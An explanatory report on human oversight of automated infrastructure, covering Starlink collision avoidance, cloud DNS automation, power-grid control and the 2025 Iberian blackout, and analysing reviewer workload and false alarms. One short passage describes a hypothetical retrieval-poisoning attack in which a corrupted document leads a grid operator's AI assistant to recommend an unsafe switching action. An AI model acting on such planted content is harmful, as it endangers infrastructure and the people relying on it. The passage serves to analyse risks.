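# Human oversight of autonomous systems that manage planetary-scale infrastructure

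## Does any single automated system manage a planetary resource today?

No AI alone runs satellite internet, cloud computing, cross-border payment messaging or the internet's naming system today. These come closest to planetary-scale infrastructure, meaning systems that people in many countries depend on at once and that no single country can easily replace. Several automated systems do run large parts of one, but most are conventional automation (software that follows rules its engineers wrote) rather than modern AI (models that learn their behaviour from data). Human oversight means watching, limiting, correcting and, if necessary, stopping a system that acts without waiting for instructions, which is harder when the system runs infrastructure on this scale.

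The operator of such a system is the organisation that runs it day to day. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to check the system, such as a company's own safety team or a government regulator.

### The nearest examples

| System | What it controls | Who runs it | Does it act without approval? | AI or conventional automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink collision avoidance | Evasive manoeuvres of a satellite fleet | SpaceX | Yes | Conventional, on SpaceX's published account |
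| Amazon's cloud address automation | The internet addresses that lead customers to a large database service | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Yes, in normal running | Conventional |
| Power-grid control | The balance of supply and demand on one regional or national grid | Grid operators, such as ERCOT in Texas | Yes for second-by-second balancing; mostly no for larger decisions | Conventional, with AI for forecasts and advice |
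| SWIFT payment messaging | Delivery of payment instructions between banks | SWIFT, a cooperative that its member institutions own | It delivers by itself, but banks decide what to send | Conventional |
| The internet's root zone | The master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .fr | The non-profit ICANN, with the company Verisign | Mostly no: staff check requests for changes | Conventional |

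Starlink is the clearest case of a machine acting alone on a large scale. The network had 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and territories by March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported from SpaceX's share prospectus, and its satellites steer around other objects by themselves. SpaceX (2026) told its American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that a satellite moves when the computed probability of a collision passes a threshold. NASA, which tested coordination between Starlink and a small swarm of its own spacecraft, says that more usually a screening system alerts people on the ground, who work out what to do.

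The cloud example is less visible. Every online service needs entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names into numerical addresses, and a large service needs hundreds of thousands. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep those entries current for one widely used database. A "Planner" checks the health and capacity of the machines that spread traffic across servers and writes a plan, which an "Enactor" applies. Both run without human approval, although people can switch them off, as AWS did worldwide after an outage in October 2025.

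No power grid spans the planet, but grids are a useful stand-in because supply and demand must balance continuously, and engineers automated that balancing decades ago. Conventional controllers send generators small corrections every few seconds without human approval. So far, AI has mostly been used to advise operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the main Texas grid, describes software that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) connects AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions towards a goal, to grid simulators. These agents run planning studies and do not control the grid. The design includes human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires.

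Of the five systems, SWIFT and the root zone have perhaps the widest reach, and their software has the least discretion. SWIFT delivers instructions that banks have already decided to send. The root zone changes after a domain's manager requests a change and staff check the request. Starlink's and Amazon's systems have real freedom to act, but each belongs to one company. No system yet combines that freedom with SWIFT's reach, so evidence on how to supervise one has to come from systems that have only one of the two.

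### Four ways to divide the work

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four ways of combining people and AI in critical infrastructure. In full automation, the system acts without routine human involvement, using safety constraints and fallback mechanisms that its designers set in advance. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human in command, people set the goals, limits and escalation rules, and the system acts within them.

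With a person "on the loop", an automated system's action goes ahead unless that person intervenes, while a person "in the loop" must approve the action first. Requiring approval is reliably safer only where inaction is harmless, which is often not the case in infrastructure.

A hypothetical hydroelectric dam shows how all four modes can operate at once. A governor on each turbine adjusts the flow of water within seconds as the grid's frequency drifts, without human approval. A scheduling program uses forecasts of incoming water to plan releases hour by hour, while an operator in the control room watches and can change the plan. Opening the spillway gates far enough to flood farmland downstream requires a duty engineer's consent. For the whole dam, a river authority has set the highest permitted water level, the minimum flow to the towns below, and the point at which staff must call the emergency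 services.

If it rains for a week, the scheduler raises its releases to the limit, then requests permission to open the gates. If the duty engineer, who is the human in the loop, does not answer, the reservoir keeps rising towards the top of the dam. The approval step has then become the hazard, so the human in command has to decide in advance what the gates do when nobody replies, and a sensible river authority will have written this down as a rule.

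Wang (2026) reports in *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* that the operator of a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River in Sichuan launched an AI platform in July 2026 for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. An official at the company's control centre told Wang that the AI model cut the time needed to analyse inflow and plan operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes. Wang does not report whether a person must approve the platform's dispatch orders before they take effect.

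Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators to run several modes together and switch between them as conditions change. Operators must also decide when to allow more autonomy for a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, sets a stricter standard, requiring evidence from rare operating conditions and not counting accumulated running hours. The stricter standard seems right for a dam, because ten dry years are poor evidence of how a system will perform in a wet one.

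### Six kinds of authority

The modes describe how people and machines share a task. They leave open which powers a given overseer holds, and there are at least six of these:

- To see: to read the system's data, plans and records.
- To advise: to recommend an action that the operator is free to refuse.
- To set limits: to fix operating limits, bounds that the system cannot cross whatever it computes.
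- To override: to replace or reverse a particular decision while the system keeps running.
- To shut down: to end the system's control altogether.
- To license: to grant, restrict or withdraw the operator's legal permission to run the system.

A body that licenses a system does not automatically hold every lesser power over it. The FCC licenses Starlink in the United States and receives a report on it twice a year. SpaceX's report of 1 July 2026 covers December 2025 to May 2026, so a manoeuvre from the first days of December reached the regulator about seven months later, as part of a total. The licence matters a great deal to the company. FOD News' *SpaceX IPO Filing Warns Orbital Debris Could Render Starlink’s Orbits ‘Unusable’* quotes the prospectus as warning that SpaceX could lose "licensing authority" if it breaks debris rules. But the power to withdraw a licence does not let the FCC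 promptly reverse a single bad manoeuvre.

An overseer may also be able to see what a system is doing without being able to command it. SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths every hour, according to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, so another satellite operator can see where a Starlink satellite is heading and ask SpaceX to move it, but cannot order the move. A third awkward combination is the power to shut a system down without the power to override its individual decisions. If the dam's night supervisor has only an off switch, then after a single mistaken release the supervisor must either tolerate the mistake or lose the whole schedule in the middle of a flood.

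A person may hold the override but be unable to tell when to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of an AI system, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. It argues that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it. An arrangement that lacks either can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. Different people usually do these three jobs, often in different organisations, which is a large part of why the six powers are held by different people.

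### Wiener's argument of 1960

The underlying worry is much older than any system in the table. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that because people build a machine, they can interfere with it whenever they like.

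He concedes that people can perhaps understand any machine they make, given enough time. But a machine can be faster than a person without being cleverer, and it may finish its task long before people understand it. Their criticism would then come too late to prevent anything, just as a driver with good brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too slowly.

Learning makes oversight harder. Wiener pointed to draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. The designer of such a machine loses track of many of the steps by which it reaches its results. To intervene, an overseer needs information as well as a means of control. Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because the brain gets no signal about where the legs are. People in that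 position may not know when to turn the machine off until it is too late.

Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In the terms above, control has to move from the person in or on the loop to the person in command.

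The argument covers less than its reputation might suggest, since it applies in full only to actions that are both fast and irrevocable. A fast mistake that people can undo next morning is a nuisance. The useful quantity is the time to harm, the interval between a wrong action and damage that no one can any longer prevent. An overseer can prevent the damage only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm.

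Faster systems leave people less time to intervene, but people can also fail to notice a problem in a slow system until it is too late. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles. The owner has six months in which to stop production, but learns only afterward that it should have stopped.

### Four conditions for real oversight

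Wiener's argument and the six powers together imply that an overseer needs information, time, authority and a safe alternative to control a system. An overseer who lacks any one of these does not control the system, even if officially responsible for it.

Overseers need information they can use about what a system did and why. Electricity companies use AI for fairly modest tasks, forecasting demand and ranking maintenance jobs, but an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but an audit would require at least that much information. Wrong information can do as much damage as missing information. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant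 draws on a document that an attacker has corrupted. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired employee accepts it. The employee had the right to refuse, but was misled by false evidence and by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The inequality above, which concerns time, already fails for some events on the North American grid. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a law firm's note, relays a warning from NERC, which sets the grid's reliability standards: very large electricity users have cut or swung their consumption within seconds, leaving control-room staff almost no time to respond. The number of decisions can also leave too little time for human approval. A person could approve one satellite manoeuvre in an hour, but Starlink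 made more than 200,000 in six months.

An overseer has authority when they hold the specific power a situation requires and everyone involved knows it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents that run computer networks, lists unclear ownership among the reasons human approval fails, along with fatigue, misplaced trust and time pressure. The review found no study focused mainly on tracking how people perform over time alongside a working agent of this kind, so although the list is a well-founded warning, nobody has yet measured how often each failure occurs.

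People need a fallback, a way for staff or simpler machines to run the resource once the main system is off. Without one, nobody will dare to shut the system down. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats the power grid as the model because grid engineers build monitoring and fallback into the design from the start. The fallback also has to work in practice. For the two highest levels of autonomy, *A-CPES* calls for a periodic drill in which the operator withdraws the AI agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over and keep the original pace. The drill is periodic because people's skill at taking over decays while the agent runs well, and the agent's own performance figures don't show that decay.

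## Who checks the system that steers the Starlink satellites?

SpaceX does most of the checking itself. The US military supplies much of the tracking data, but the military, the FCC and other satellite operators don't control individual manoeuvres.

Two satellites on crossing orbits can meet at more than 10 kilometres a second, so nobody can prevent a collision in the last moments. The danger usually appears in the data a day or more earlier, which leaves people enough time to intervene in any single manoeuvre.

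### From a radar track to a change of course

Engineers call a predicted close approach a conjunction. Avoiding one takes five steps:

1. A US military unit, now the 19th Space Defense Squadron, tracks satellites and debris and keeps a catalogue of their orbits.
2. SpaceX uploads a forecast of each satellite's path to Space-Track, the military's data-sharing website. Starlink tells other operators that each forecast covers 72 hours and includes an estimate of its own error.
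3. The squadron compares such forecasts with its catalogue about every eight hours and sends out a message for each close approach it finds.
4. SpaceX passes the messages up to its satellites, whose onboard computers work out the probability of a collision.
5. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the satellite plans a short burn of its thruster and carries it out. In 2021 it usually did this about 12 hours before the closest approach.

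The last two steps need no human approval. NASA's 2021 *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX states that Starlink automates both the risk assessment and the manoeuvre. In a presentation to the FCC, quoted by the fan site Tesmanian, SpaceX said that satellites do this "without human input" while people keep an oversight role. SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), reports over 1,000 automated manoeuvres a day in 2025. That seems inconsistent with SpaceX's reports to the FCC, whose totals for the year to November 2025 average about 800 a day, though the prospectus may count manoeuvres differently.

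Press coverage has called the system AI-powered, but the process SpaceX describes is a probability calculation and a fixed threshold.

The probability depends on how close the two objects should pass and on how wrong the forecast might be. In a simplified version of the standard calculation, let R be the combined radius of the two objects, d the forecast miss distance, and σ the typical forecast error. If R is much smaller than σ, then

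P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

If two objects have a combined radius of 10 metres and are forecast to miss each other by one kilometre, the probability of a collision depends on the typical error in the forecast. With an error of 200 metres, the probability is about 5 in a billion and no manoeuvre is needed. At 500 metres it rises to about 3 in 100,000, but at 50 kilometres it drops to 2 in 100 million, because the other object could be almost anywhere. Moderately poor data therefore cause needless manoeuvres, and very poor data can hide a real danger. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance, which may catch some dangerous encounters that have a low calculated probability.

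People at SpaceX still plan the satellites' routes and answer the phone. SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) describes how, weeks before a satellite climbs to its working altitude, the company sets a route that stays outside a zone around the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station. The zone extends 5 kilometres above and below each station, 40 kilometres to either side, and 1,000 kilometres ahead and behind. The satellite steers itself along the route. If a new forecast puts the route inside the zone, software alerts the staff, who plan a new route.

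This works only if the stations announce their own manoeuvres. If a station raises its orbit by one kilometre and a satellite reaches its altitude a week later, the station will by then be more than 1,000 kilometres along its path from where SpaceX expected it.

Other operators can phone Starlink's duty staff at any hour. Wccftech's *Starlink Responds To NASA Concerns & Shares Key Safety Features* quotes a company statement that staff can command a satellite not to manoeuvre if the other operator would rather do it. So people are on the loop for individual manoeuvres, and they control the routes and the threshold.

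### What the stricter threshold buys and costs

SpaceX told the FCC that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. Together they averaged about 1,140 a day, or one every 76 seconds, far too many for a duty team to approve one by one. A Starlink satellite now moves when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher.

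A large fleet needs to manoeuvre at a lower collision probability than a small one. An operator that ignored 10,000 conjunctions, each with a collision probability just under 1 in 10,000, should expect about one collision. A company with three satellites might need decades to meet that many conjunctions, whereas Starlink's satellites made 20 times that many manoeuvres in six months. Automation makes the lower threshold practical, since a company that needed a person to approve each burn would have to tolerate more risk per encounter.

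Even so, Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, estimated that a collision risk of about one in a million remains after each manoeuvre, in an interview for *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). He expects Starlink's lifetime total to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, that many manoeuvres would give about a 63% chance of at least one collision.

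Lewis's figure is a round number and looks high for a system that already moves satellites when the collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million. If the leftover risk equalled that threshold, the same calculation would give 26%, and at a tenth of the threshold it would give only 3%. SpaceX's July report doesn't include a figure for leftover risk, so the FCC cannot tell from it which of these estimates is closest. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it has not yet lost a satellite because of a failure in the avoidance system.

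Cautious maneuvering uses fuel, which shortens a satellite's working life. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts". Drag from the upper atmosphere changes with solar activity and is hard to forecast, so many of the alarms are false. He also pointed out that doubling the number of satellites in a band of altitudes roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might come close to each other.

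The number of manoeuvres has risen quickly. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 50,666 for one half-year and 144,404 for the next, which ended in May 2025. The following two half-years had 148,696 and 207,152. But these totals are a poor measure of danger, because the fleet was growing and SpaceX has changed the collision risk at which a satellite manoeuvres, which was 1 in 100,000 in 2021. Lowering that threshold increases the number of manoeuvres even if the danger stays the same.

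### What the FCC can do with a bad report

SpaceX says the reports stem from voluntary commitments that the FCC recorded in two licensing orders, in April 2021 and December 2022. The licence now requires an extra report if three first-generation satellites suffer disposal failures within a year, meaning that SpaceX can no longer steer them down safely. SpaceX mentions no similar trigger for failures of collision avoidance.

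The FCC asks SpaceX how many conjunctions, or close approaches, it identified and how many led to action. In its July report, SpaceX gives the number of manoeuvres but not the total number of conjunctions. Without that total, the FCC cannot work out how often the software detected a close approach and left the satellite on course. A dangerous error would most likely be among those cases.

SpaceX must also list each case in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. It counted 22 such cases, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres.

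| Cause, according to SpaceX | Cases | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar predictions | 12 | Five involved RBSP A, a retired NASA probe |
| New satellites that entered Starlink's orbits without enough screening | 5 | Three came from one Chinese launch in December 2025 |
| An outage of the Space-Track website | 3 | The warnings arrived too late for a burn |
| Steerable satellites with a poor forecast or none | 2 | One was Russian |

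By SpaceX's classification, none of the 22 cases began with a fault in Starlink's own software. That may well be right, but the FCC would need the original warning messages and the satellites' logs to check it.

If a report revealed a serious problem, the FCC could ask questions, impose a fine or, in the extreme case, withdraw the licence. It seems unlikely to cut off ten million subscribers over a few missed manoeuvres. SpaceX keeps applying for more satellites, and the FCC has more usable power when it considers the next application. Pultarova reports a request for a constellation of 100,000.

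At that stage, however, the rules have tended to take collision avoidance for granted. In a dispute with its competitor Viasat, SpaceX (2020) relied on an FCC presumption that a satellite able to manoeuvre poses essentially zero risk of collision. Viasat had assumed that working satellites take no avoiding action. Viasat's assumption was plainly too harsh, but the FCC's presumption leaves untested whether a satellite will manoeuvre when it should. The application form asks for a description of the propulsion system and the parts it depends on, as a separate SpaceX filing shows, but a good thruster won't prevent a collision if the software fires it at the wrong time. Sgobba makes the seemingly modest request that regulators, before granting a licence, demand a forecast of yearly manoeuvres and evidence that the satellites carry enough fuel and automation to make them.

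### What other governments can do

Other countries can keep Starlink out of their markets. SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that national regulators may refuse it permission to operate or to use its radio frequencies. The company would lose customers after a refusal, but its satellites would still pass over the country and steer themselves.

China tried diplomacy, complaining to the United Nations in December 2021 that its Tiangong space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites that year. NASA had also raised concerns about collisions. In February 2022 SpaceX published details, previously only hinted at, of how its satellites avoid collisions, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*. The planning memo followed two months later and promises Tiangong the same treatment as the International Space Station. The publicity may have helped China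 get a written policy, but China gained no control over any satellite.

### Deciding who moves

If two steerable satellites both move to avoid a collision, they may steer into each other. SpaceX acknowledged in a statement quoted in Tesmanian's *SpaceX’s Starlink Orbital Space Safety Plan* that the industry has no standard automated way to decide which satellite should move. Operators decide by email, by phone or by standing agreement.

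In late August 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) and SpaceX emailed about a possible collision between a Starlink satellite and Aeolus, ESA's wind-measuring satellite. The estimated probability was about 1 in 50,000, and neither side saw a need to move. It then rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX later said that a bug in its paging system had kept the duty operator from seeing the follow-up messages. ESA, which understood that SpaceX had no plans to act, moved Aeolus on 2 September. The fault that SpaceX admitted was in communication between the two teams, so better avoidance software would not have fixed it.

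SpaceX overrode the system in 2021 during an encounter between a Starlink satellite and one belonging to OneWeb, a rival internet constellation. The only detailed account is a letter to the FCC from Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, who was responding to OneWeb's criticism in the press. OneWeb emailed SpaceX on 1 April about a warning from the US military. On a call the next day, SpaceX advised waiting for newer tracking data. But OneWeb needed longer than SpaceX to plan a manoeuvre, so it decided to move its own satellite and asked SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite. SpaceX did so and confirmed it. OneWeb's satellite moved on 3 April, 41 hours after the first email.

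By then, newer data had put the risk below the level at which either company needed to act, and the satellites passed more than a kilometre apart. OneWeb's chief lobbyist told the Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had switched the system off and "couldn't do anything to avoid a collision". SpaceX agrees that it switched the system off but disagrees with OneWeb about what that meant.

If Goldman's chronology is right, one operator had to commit earlier and on worse data because it was slower than the other. The override also created a risk, because with automatic avoidance off, that Starlink satellite would have depended on SpaceX's staff to notice any other object in its way. The command SpaceX described in 2022, which makes a satellite hold its course for one event, is narrower and safer.

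The 2021 agreement with NASA removes the need to negotiate each time spacecraft might come too close. NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths, and the Starlink satellites move to avoid them. If a NASA mission needs to change course at short notice, NASA tries to give at least eight hours' warning. SpaceX reports any satellite that can no longer steer, and NASA may then have to move its spacecraft instead. Both sides need only make "reasonable efforts" under the agreement, which creates no new legal claims if something goes wrong.

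NASA has thus agreed not to maneuver its spacecraft because it expects a private company's software to move the Starlink satellites out of the way. In return, SpaceX has agreed to tell NASA as soon as possible about changes to its avoidance process that affect the agency. The duties listed for the two sides do not give NASA the right to inspect the software or veto changes to it.

SpaceX uses a different arrangement for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits on the way to their own. The visiting satellite's operator is responsible for avoiding a collision while the closest approach is still far off, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. If the handover came 24 hours before the closest approach, for example, the operator could plan a manoeuvre at its own pace until then, and the Starlink satellite would still have a day to move if the operator did nothing or too little.

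This seems the best of the arrangements. The slower operator acts in the early hours and the faster one in the late hours, and a missed email does no harm because both know in advance who acts when. But both operators must publish accurate forecasts. SpaceX says it coordinated with others hundreds of times in the six months, and that other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times outside such agreements.

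### When the other operator's data are missing

On 12 December 2025 Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice-president, said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had come within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite and that nobody had coordinated with SpaceX beforehand. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it had chosen its launch time to avoid known objects and that the encounter came almost 48 hours after it released its satellites, when its mission was over.

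Both statements can be true, because the launch company may consider its job finished before anyone else has begun to track the satellite properly. SpaceX describes a gap of a day to several weeks between the end of launch screening and the US military finishing its cataloguing of the new satellites. SpaceX reduces the problem for its own launches by releasing satellites at around 300 kilometres, below most other traffic, and uploading forecasts as soon as it can. Three of the 22 failures in its July report involved satellites from this launch.

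A second encounter in late 2025 involved a Starlink satellite that was already steering itself. A forum commenter, pjscott, quoted SpaceX's account from the announcement of Stargaze, the company's own tracking service. The other satellite's operator was not sharing forecasts, and SpaceX expected the two satellites to pass about 9,000 metres apart. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change and published a new trajectory. The military's screening runs every eight hours, so the manoeuvre and the encounter could both have fallen between two runs.

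SpaceX complains to the FCC that many operators publish no forecasts of their satellites' paths or contact details, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither. Some published forecasts contain physically impossible paths, and others understate their error. SpaceX asks regulators to check the quality of all operators' data and require them all to report as SpaceX does.

SpaceX has a commercial interest in this, as it has repeatedly urged the FCC to extend its obligations to rivals licensed abroad. Its figures suggest that the problem is wider than two countries. Five Chinese satellites were among the ten objects that caused the most Starlink manoeuvres in the latest half-year, but together accounted for only about 3% of all manoeuvres. Bela's *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink* reports a similar share for seven Chinese objects in the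 half-year before. Whatever SpaceX's motive, the request is a good one, because automatic avoidance can be no better than the forecasts it receives.

Even with better data, someone would still have to decide who may use which orbits. Lewis told Pultarova that the only safe way to run several large constellations is to keep their orbits apart, but China's Thousand Sails is expected to use some of the same regions as Starlink. Separation would also let the first company to fill an altitude shut everyone else out. The FCC can set terms for SpaceX but cannot assign altitudes to a Chinese constellation that does not need an American licence.

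## How much can a person review at machine speed?

A person who has to check each action can review very little at machine speed, though speed is only one of the reasons. In the last minute of the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the failure happened too fast for anyone in the control room to keep up. Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres come slowly enough for about a dozen people to check every one. But wrong actions are rare, and people who have approved dozens of harmless requests tend to approve a dangerous one too.

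### The last 84 seconds of the Iberian grid

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission-grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find the cause, led by two experts from unaffected grid operators, according to its report *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The automation that mattered was conventional, mostly generator controls and protective switches.

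Spain's grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and lines without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Control-room staff could lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to decide on each connection and issue the command manually.

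The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Additional details come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

| Time | What happened | Time left before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage swung back and forth in two main episodes. Spanish and French staff calmed them by cutting exports and connecting lines. Spanish staff also disconnected some reactors, because the voltage was low. | 30 minutes at the start |
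| 12:22 to 12:32 | The voltage rose but stayed within limits. Staff began reconnecting reactors and asked a gas plant to start. | 11 minutes at the start |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage began to climb at many points as solar and wind plants cut their output. | 84 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. | 27 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, a loss of 727 megawatts. | 8 seconds |
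| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces began to disconnect, a loss of 928 megawatts. | 7 seconds |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. | 5 seconds |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected. | 3 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected and the grid collapsed. | None |

Generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. Many of the generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection raised the voltage for the rest and triggered more. After the Granada transformer disconnected, staff had about 22 seconds before the two countries began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. In that time they would have had to notice the rise, work out its cause, choose a remedy and carry it out.

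Staff would have struggled at each step. They had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reported. They also could not see most rooftop solar panels, many of which were switching off. The right remedy was not obvious, because minutes earlier staff had disconnected reactors to raise a voltage that was too low. Although 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was still unused at 12:32, staff could not connect it by hand in time.

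Taking over from a machine is slow even when the task is familiar. In a driving-simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. An operator as slow as the slowest driver would have spent almost all of the 27 seconds between the first disconnection and the collapse taking control, before diagnosing anything.

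People had more influence earlier. Between 12:22 and 12:32 they could in principle have connected more reactors, though this is easier to recommend in hindsight, because the voltage was still within limits and another swing might have pulled it down again. Staff saw that they needed more plants able to control voltage, but the gas plant they chose needed an hour and a half to start, so it would not have helped until about 14:00. The time needed to act therefore includes the equipment's delay as well as the time someone takes to give the order.

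The decisions that mattered most came days or years before the cascade. Red Eléctrica works out in advance how many conventional power stations must run each day to control the voltage. Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in the rest of Europe, and let some generators disconnect at that same 435. Solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they stopped holding the voltage down. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

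Red Eléctrica puts most of the blame on the generators. It says that several disconnected while the voltage at their connection to the grid was still within limits, and that conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It has an obvious interest in saying so. The panel faulted the generators on both counts, but it also criticised the manual switching of reactors and the narrow safety margin.

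Faster machines would have helped only if they had done the right thing. The grid's automatic defences cut off customers within seconds, as intended, but their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers raises the voltage, so by Red Eléctrica's account the defences spread the problem. The panel recommends both new defences against fast voltage rises and automatic control of the reactors. For this one task, then, the experts want people to decide beforehand how the automatic control should behave instead of operating the reactors themselves.

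### How many reviewers a system would need

Where there is enough time for a review, the next limit is the number of people available. The number who must be at work at any moment is

reviewers = actions per hour × hours per review.

Starlink's 1,140 manoeuvres a day come to 47.5 an hour. If each review takes 15 minutes, the company needs about 12 reviewers on duty at any time. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40 would take about 50 employees, plus cover for holidays and illness. That is too many for an ordinary duty team, but a company with ten million subscribers could afford them, so volume alone doesn't rule out human approval of every manoeuvre.

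Twelve reviewers is the bare minimum, however, because they would be busy 99% of the time and a queue would form whenever several manoeuvres came at once. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly two hours. With 14 reviewers the wait falls to about three minutes. A two-hour wait would perhaps be acceptable for a satellite that plans its manoeuvre 12 hours ahead, but not for a power grid.

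A system that takes 1,000 actions a second takes 3.6 million an hour. Reviewing each action for 15 minutes would require 900,000 reviewers at work at once, which means employing nearly 3.8 million. Cutting each review to ten seconds would reduce the number at work to 10,000, but few people can check a consequential decision that quickly. The dozen people who could review all of Starlink's manoeuvres could review about one in 76,000 of this system's actions. They might discover a recurring fault, but they would almost never stop a particular mistake.

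### Why most of a reviewer's stops would be mistaken

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when wrong actions are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is wrong, and that a reviewer stops 90% of the wrong actions and 1% of the sound ones. A million actions would then turn out like this:

| | Wrong actions | Sound actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,901 |
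| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The reviewer makes 10,089 stops, of which 90 are justified. That is about 1 in 112, even though the reviewer is right about 99% of the actions. In general, if p is the share of actions that are wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and f the share of sound actions that the reviewer stops, then

justified share of stops = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, false alarms swamp the true ones unless f is tiny too.

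With the same error rates, the Starlink-sized team would stop 11 or 12 manoeuvres a day, and about one stop every ten days would be justified. On average, each of the 50 employees would make one justified stop every 16 months. In the same period, each would also make about 111 mistaken stops and eventually learn from a colleague that nothing had been wrong.

Reviewers who learned from this experience would stop trusting their own suspicions. Any given suspicion is probably unfounded, but they would still be wrong to ignore it. Their feedback is lopsided, because a mistaken stop causes an immediate delay and perhaps an argument, while a mistaken approval may go unnoticed for months.

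With these figures, stopping an action is worthwhile if letting a wrong one through would do more than 111 times as much harm as stopping a sound one. An irreversible mistake in a payment system could easily do that much more harm than a few minutes' delay. Collision avoidance is a harder case, because a reviewer who blocks a sound manoeuvre may cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

A reviewer could respond by stopping fewer actions. If this cut the mistaken stops to 0.1% of sound actions and the catch rate to 60%, about 1 stop in 18 would be justified, but 40 wrong actions in every million would get through instead of 10. A better remedy is to have a second reviewer check every stop before it takes effect. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, 81 of the 181 remaining stops are justified, or 45%, while the catch rate falls only to 81%.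 However, two people with the same training who look at the same screen may well make the same mistakes.

### What happens when people supervise machines

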